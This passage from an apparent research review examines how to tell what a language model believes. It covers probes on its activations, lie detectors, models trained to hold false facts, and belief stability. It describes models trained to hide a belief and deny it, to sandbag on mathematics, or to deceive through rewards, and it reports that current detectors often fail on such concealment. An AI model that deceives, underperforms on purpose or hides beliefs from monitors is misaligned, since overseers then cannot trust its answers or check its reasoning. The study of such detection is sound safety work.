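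Some of the false texts were not clearly false. In one question, about the rubber object that hockey players hit, the correct answer is "puck" and the wrong one is "ball". But a sample news report describes a street hockey tournament, and street hockey players do use a ball, so a model that learned "ball" from such texts may have learned a true fact about street hockey.

The heaviest training also appears to have damaged the models. Early on, a model could defend its new answer in coherent sentences, for example by stating that helium has four protons (it has two). After more than 1,000 training steps, it kept the false answer, but its explanations broke down into fragments and repetition. Scores on a test of common sense also fell sharply. Such a model's preference for the wrong answer is poor evidence of belief, because the model can no longer use or explain that answer.

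The change carried over only partly to Russian. When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian, they found that training had made correct answers less common, as in English. But the English responses increasingly gave the trained falsehood, while more of the Russian ones gave neither the correct answer nor the false one. The training seems to have weakened the old answer in both languages but established the new one mainly in English. Slocum and colleagues' method uses more varied documents and mixes in ordinary text, which may be why their models could apply a false fact more widely.

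### Models trained to hide something

Researchers who test lie detectors often train models to conceal a fact or a behaviour, then treat the denials as lies. A denial is a lie only if the model believes what it is denying. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may know that these answers are wrong, it may have learned that the name changes which answer is right, or it may be giving a trained response that has little to do with its beliefs.

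Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, surveyed seven families of openly available models of this kind. For three families, the developers had verified only that the model behaved as intended. One of these was a set of models trained to underperform on tests, and its developers wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Three other families had been tested more carefully, but a model might still have passed those tests by giving a trained response. In one of these families, the model gives hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training, but it could have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

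The strongest evidence came from the seventh family, Gender Secret, whose models treat the user as male or female but deny knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues tested these models on new tasks where gender mattered only indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, which requires a masculine or feminine form. The original female version still treated the user as male in 23% of cases, and a later male version from another team did so in 49%. Because the masculine is the usual default in French, results from the female versions are more informative.

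The institute then trained 13 models of its own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They cover seven hidden behaviours, including treating the user as a woman, inventing academic citations, and deliberately doing badly at mathematics in English. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing it and collected the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions, including its written reasoning. They discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief, had another model make small corrections to the rest, and trained the base model on these responses without the system prompt.

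In the published example, the model notes in its reasoning that the user is female and chooses the French feminine "allée". When the user asks whether the model believes they are male or female, it again refers to a woman in its reasoning, but in its reply it denies having any information about the user's gender. This is better evidence of a lie than a denial alone, because the model uses the fact in one task and conceals it in another.

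The training text included the reasoning, so the models might have learned to write about a belief without relying on it. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested six of the 13 models on unfamiliar tasks. On average, the Gender Secret models showed the expected behaviour in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. A model with a firm belief could still score below 100%, because some tasks have good answers that do not depend on the belief. For the other seven models, the evidence is mainly the written reasoning.

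Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure is circular. To show that a model is lying, they must first show that it believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. The test therefore includes only lies that the method can expose in at least one setting, and leaves out any model that hides its belief in all of them. The method also favours detectors that work in a similar way. A language model that read the reasoning was best at finding these lies, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their lies.

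Known facts reduce this problem because a researcher can collect evidence of the belief before the model has any reason to lie. In a separate test, Cooney and colleagues prompted each model to lie about trivia questions it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Claude had first removed questions with wrong or multiple answers. The difficulty with role-play remains, and they accept that some of their prompts may lead a model to adopt the false answer sincerely.

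They recommend verifying uncertain beliefs in several contexts and avoiding cases where a false answer could be a reflex. The check must also leave the belief unchanged. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably does no harm, but if the researcher also supplies part of the answer, the model may complete it without having believed it before.

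## Evidence from the model's internal states

The tests described so far rely on a model's answers, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that hides it in every answer or cannot retrieve it. Probes may help, because they use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. But a probe only learns to reproduce the labels its makers give to a set of statements, so what it measures depends on which statements they choose.

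### How researchers train a truth probe

Researchers first collect statements known to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each statement through the model and save the activations from one layer, usually at the end of the statement, because the model has processed all the words by then. The probe takes only these activations as input, not the text, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe until its scores match the true/false labels as closely as possible. The researchers then test it on new statements, preferably about a different subject.

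Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a very simple probe. If μ<sub>true</sub> and μ<sub>false</sub> are the average activations for true and false statements, and *x* is the activations for a new statement, then

θ = μ<sub>true</sub> − μ<sub>false</sub>, and score = σ(θ · *x*),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The probe classifies a statement as true if θ · *x* is positive.

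A probe meant to detect truth can instead detect close association, such as the link between "Beijing" and "China". For example, if a model had only two activations, one for truth and one for association, the probe could be responding to the one for association.

| Statement | Truth | Association | θ · *x*, trained on the top two rows | θ · *x*, trained on all four rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is in Australia | +1 | +1 | 4 | 2 |
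| Canberra is in Canada | −1 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| Canberra is not in Australia | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Canberra is not in Canada | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

With only the top two rows, θ is (2, 2), and the probe separates those statements perfectly but can only guess on the negated ones. With all four rows, the association cancels out, θ is (2, 0), and the probe classifies every statement correctly. If the association activation were larger than the truth activation, the first probe would label the true negated statements false and the false ones true.

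### Levinstein and Herrmann's objection

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on Meta's LLaMA 30B with statements that Azaria and Mitchell had collected about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, science and inventions, and with a set about capitals. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. Accuracy was 72 to 77% for companies, 81 to 83% for science and about 97% for capitals, which overlapped heavily with the cities set. They then negated some of the science statements.

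| Layer | Science statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, company negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated statements, so these probes probably picked up a mixture of truth and something else. The last column is stronger evidence against the probes, because those probes were also trained on the original, affirmative versions of the test statements.

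Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more varied training would improve the probes. They still expect similar failures elsewhere because, for any statements that researchers can label with confidence, truth nearly coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed.

Some of the statements are also hard to label. The science set includes the claim that humans have five senses, which Levinstein and Herrmann say is not unambiguously true (people also have a sense of balance, for example). A probe that classifies this claim as true may have learned to detect statements that sound like a science textbook rather than statements that are true.

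Another method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement *s* and its negation, and penalises it by

(1 − *p*(*s*) − *p*(not *s*))² + min(*p*(*s*), *p*(not *s*))².

The first term pushes the two scores to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. But a probe can satisfy both by detecting the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann's probes met these conditions almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57% of the time, where 50% is the lowest possible score.

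### Replies from better statement sets

Marks and Tegmark built sets of simple, uncontroversial statements and their negations. These sets help separate truth from likelihood, because a model usually gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though the resulting statement is false. In Llama 2 70B, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations, so a probe that identifies true statements in both sets cannot simply be detecting likely text.

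*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that true and false statements separated along clear directions in the models' activations, and that these directions were more general in larger models. In Llama 2 13B, the direction from false to true for statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" was opposite to the one for "*x* is smaller than *y*", while in the 70B model it was the same for both.

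They also tested whether the model uses this information, which is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief. They gave a model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced selected activations with those from the same statement about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement made the model more likely to label it "TRUE". This is better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy, since a probe can find information that the model never uses.

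Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why models would develop such a representation. True statements tend to appear near other true ones, so a model that tracks whether a text has been accurate can better predict what comes next. They reproduced this in a one-layer model, which first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. This helps to answer the claim that representing truth would not help a model predict text. However, the learned representation could be closer to one of the kind of thing accurate texts contain than to one of truth.

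Later findings differ on how general these directions are. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama 3.1 8B, though on some topics they did worse with "or". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes to judge Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on several tasks and found that they generally failed on other tasks. When training forced each probe to rely on few activations, probes for different tasks shared almost none. The two results are compatible if models represent the truth of short statements in a shared way, but not the correctness of longer answers. Short statements are the more relevant case for datasets of known facts.

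### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

A probe is most useful when a model's answer and its belief may differ, as in lying or role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, in three situations where truth conflicts with something that normally accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** The prompt includes examples in which wrong answers earn points, so the model finds the next wrong answer likelier than the right one.
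- **Persona belief:** The model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but may or may not express it.
- **Compliance:** The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 means guessing and 0 means getting every comparison backwards. The last column comes from the dataset of personas who deny established facts. In this version, the true and false answers follow the same persona prompt, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising the prompt.

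| What the probe learned from | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| The same statements in chat format | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Stories about honest and deceptive characters | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
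| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new training set | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests on this model. All but one scored below 0.5 on compliance, and the exception got persona belief exactly backwards. Putting an answer in the wrong brackets is also a mistake, so these probes may track whether a response is acceptable rather than whether it is true.

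The chat format explains only part of the failure. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained a probe on plain text from the same model that still scored 0.92 on plain statements presented as chat. The drop to 0.61 in the table is therefore probably due more to free-form answers and personas. According to the paper, its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

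Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe shows how much the training set matters. They trained it on statements in chat format and their negations, added a third subject, and included questions where the prompt asks for the wrong answer. They labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct, so on these questions the obedient answer and the likelier answer were both labelled false. They acknowledge that the perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, since they built the training set to remove these confusions. The score of 0.98 under persona prompts is stronger evidence, because the training set contained no such personas.

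*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) also found that the contexts used to train a probe determined whether it recovered the truth. When a model answers honestly, its output matches the truth, so a probe trained only on honest contexts may track either the output or the truth. For a model that had learned through rewards to deceive, a probe trained on both honest and deceptive contexts recovered the truth perfectly.

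These replies show that some probes failed because of their training sets, but they do not guarantee that the next probe will work. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" passed all three tests almost perfectly, which contradicts the general claim that every earlier probe fails at least one. Yet it scored only 0.17 under persona prompts, so something else must have caused that failure. Cooney and colleagues, who developed the probe, evaluated it alongside three other detectors. All four worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie. But on models trained to conceal a belief, every detector that used activations or token probabilities did much worse. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

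### Facts that a model never produces

Within a single question, a probe only has to rank answers, which avoids some of these problems. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used this approach to test whether models store facts that they do not express. They pair each correct answer to a question, including different wordings, with each plausible wrong one, and calculate

*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

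The score can be *external*, using only the model's output probabilities, or *internal*, here from a probe. External scores include the probability that the model generates an answer and the probability that it calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if its average *K* is higher with an internal score than with every external score by a clear margin.

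One example is asking Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
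| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The facts came from EntityQuestions, the dataset used to develop SliCK. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it.

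The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. Each correct answer was paired with a wrong one sampled from the model at temperature 2. Including questions that the model could not answer might have taught the probe to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers. Using invented wrong answers could have taught it to detect unlikely text.

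The probe had a higher *K* than every external score for all four relations in all three models. On average, it exceeded the best external score by 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% with the added requirements that no other wording of the correct answer had appeared and that the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

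Luck explains little of this, because the grading figures for the questions about spouses imply roughly 200 different answers per question, and a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. But the probe could rank an answer first without being confident in it. It gave Volvo Buses a score of only 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers. The two correct answers also repeat a word from the question, which could have helped.

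The style of the answers may also affect how the probe ranks them. In the probe's training data, every correct answer exactly matched a name in the dataset, while the wrong answers came from highly random sampling. The probe may therefore have learned to favour tidy names, including the added reference answers. To test this, researchers could add a wrong but tidy name from another question about the same relation and count how often the probe ranks it first.

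A probe that is more accurate than a model's output may not mean that the model knows more than it expresses. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that a probe on GPT-J, an early model, judged factual claims correctly 71.0% of the time, while the model's own output was right 50.4% of the time. But in most of the paper's tests, the probe and the output were rarely both confident when they disagreed. The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained another model, GPT-2 XL, directly on such examples, its output was more accurate than the probe on two of three datasets. *Inside-Out* has the same imbalance, because its probe was trained on 2,000 questions and the external scores had no training.

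### What hidden knowledge means for sample-based filters

When an answer never appears in 1,000 independent samples, its true rate is very probably below 0.3%. A sample-based filter can therefore show that the model almost never gives the answer, but not that the model has stored nothing about it. If the stricter 7.2% figure is accurate, the probe could pick out the right answer for about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong. Researchers who want to teach a model facts it has never learned should not rely on sampling alone, however many samples they draw.

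Filters for known facts do not have this problem. They leave out facts that the model stores but never states. A study of lying should exclude these facts because the model has no neutral answer for a lie to contradict. If the model answers "BMW" to the question about the bus, the probe's ranking is not enough to call the answer a lie.

Hidden knowledge matters more when a researcher wants to list a model's false beliefs. When asked to judge the candidates, Gemma rated Volvo Buses slightly above BMW, even though it would probably answer BMW in most samples and so might seem to believe it firmly. Before calling a repeated error a false belief, a researcher can ask the model to judge both its usual answer and the reference answer, which takes little extra work and does not require a probe.

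Generating the right answer remains the main obstacle. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the samples.

### Familiar and unfamiliar surroundings

Researchers have also used probes to study how easily a model's beliefs change. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, first posted in November 2025, Dies, Maynard and colleagues tested whether 21 open models would stop accepting true statements after receiving other statements that are neither true nor false in the real world. The true statements were about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings.

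Some of these other statements came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The researchers put 100 statements of one kind before a question asking whether a real statement was true, false or neither. They then calculated the retraction rate, the share of true statements that a model accepted without this text but no longer accepted with it. The table gives the median across models. It has two figures for invented names, one for the set whose letter patterns imitate real names and one for the set that imitates fictional names.

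| Subject | After fictional statements | After statements with invented names |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 27% | 51% and 53% |
| Word meanings | 34% | 49% and 67% |

Unfamiliar text therefore usually caused more retractions. The retracted statements often involved rare concepts, technical terms or ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is a city in Ohio as well as the capital of Peru.

After 100 sentences about places that do not exist, "neither true nor false" may seem the expected answer, so these rates don't mean that models stopped believing half of what they knew about cities. The options were also always in the same order, with "true" first. As with challenges from a user, a follow-up task that uses the fact would be a better test of changed belief.

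Dies and colleagues also retrained a probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. The probe then rejected fewer than 8% of the true statements it had previously accepted, and fewer than 2% of those about cities. These low rates show that the probe was not very sensitive to those labels. But retraining changed only the labels, not the model's activations, so the rates provide little evidence about whether the model's beliefs would survive new information.

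The study also cannot measure familiarity directly, because the models' training text is not public. The researchers inferred it from the statements' sources and checked that the models assigned lower probabilities to the words in the invented statements. They acknowledge that this does not fully separate familiarity from related factors, such as how much of the training text covered each subject.

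### Graded belief stability

The measure of belief stability that Dies and colleagues proposed in September 2026 also relies on probes. They trained a probe to give every statement three probabilities, for true, false and neither, using invented names as examples of "neither". If "true" is the most probable, the statement counts as a belief. The model's *non-disbeliefs* are its beliefs and the statements for which "neither" is the most probable. The stability of a belief *P* is then

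γ(*P*) = (number of other non-disbeliefs *x* for which Pr(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of other non-disbeliefs).

The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs in that subject. A second probe, trained on sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*," estimates Pr(*P* | *x*), the probability of *P* if *x* is true.

The invented figures below apply this to the earlier example of Oslo and Paris. The model gives both beliefs a probability of 0.95, and the threshold is 0.60.

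| Other statement *x* | Oslo is in Norway, given *x* | Paris is in France, given *x* |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Surat is in India | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| The other of the two beliefs | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Stability | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1 |

Dies and colleagues applied the measure to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, in the same three subjects as the familiarity study.

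| Subject | Mean stability (median across models) | Variation in stability explained by belief probability |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.88 | 46% |
| Medical treatments | 0.71 | 39% |
| Word meanings | 0.74 | 47% |

A belief's probability alone thus explained less than half of the variation in stability. Some of the rest was not noise, since 99.0% of pairs of models still tended to agree on which statements were unusually stable or fragile after the researchers removed the part that probability could predict. The agreement was modest, with median correlations between 0.23 and 0.31.

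Dies and colleagues concede that this agreement does not prove that the models' beliefs are related to one another in similar ways. The researchers gave all the models the same statements and used the same kind of probe on each. A statement about Lima could look fragile in every model because it is ambiguous. The sets also include negated statements, and if the second probe handles "not" poorly inside a longer sentence, it will make the same statements look fragile across models.

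The published counts imply that a model that classified every statement about cities correctly would have about 1,100 non-disbeliefs in the test set. At a stability of 0.88, a belief would fall below the threshold for roughly 130 of them. Very few statements in the set can conflict with a claim about Oslo, so most of these failures must involve irrelevant statements, such as one about Surat. Either irrelevant text weakens the model's belief, or the probe is less accurate on longer sentences. Calculating stability separately for related and unrelated statements would help to show which.

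The absolute scores also depend on the method. The threshold is set by a single statement, the weakest belief in the set, and can in principle be as low as one third. When Dies and colleagues estimated the conditional probabilities differently, stability scores moved much closer to 1, but the ranking of statements stayed similar. So a score of 0.88 is meaningful only when compared with other scores from the same method.

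To see whether stability predicts behaviour, researchers paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. They asked each model whether a statement was true or false, then challenged its answer three times with messages such as "I'm not convinced." Movement is the average size of the change in the probability of the model's first answer from one turn to the next. If that probability went from 0.95 to 0.85, then 0.80, then 0.90, movement would be (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.08.

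The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 10 of the 12 models for each subject, or 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The typical difference was small, at 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medical treatments and 0.022 for word meanings. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below it in one. The direction is fairly consistent, but the 36 results are not independent because the combinations share statements and involve related models.

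Differences of one to three percentage points are too small for stability to be useful yet in choosing individual facts for a study of persuasion. A researcher can measure fragility more directly by challenging each known fact a few times in a pilot, which does not require access to the model's activations.
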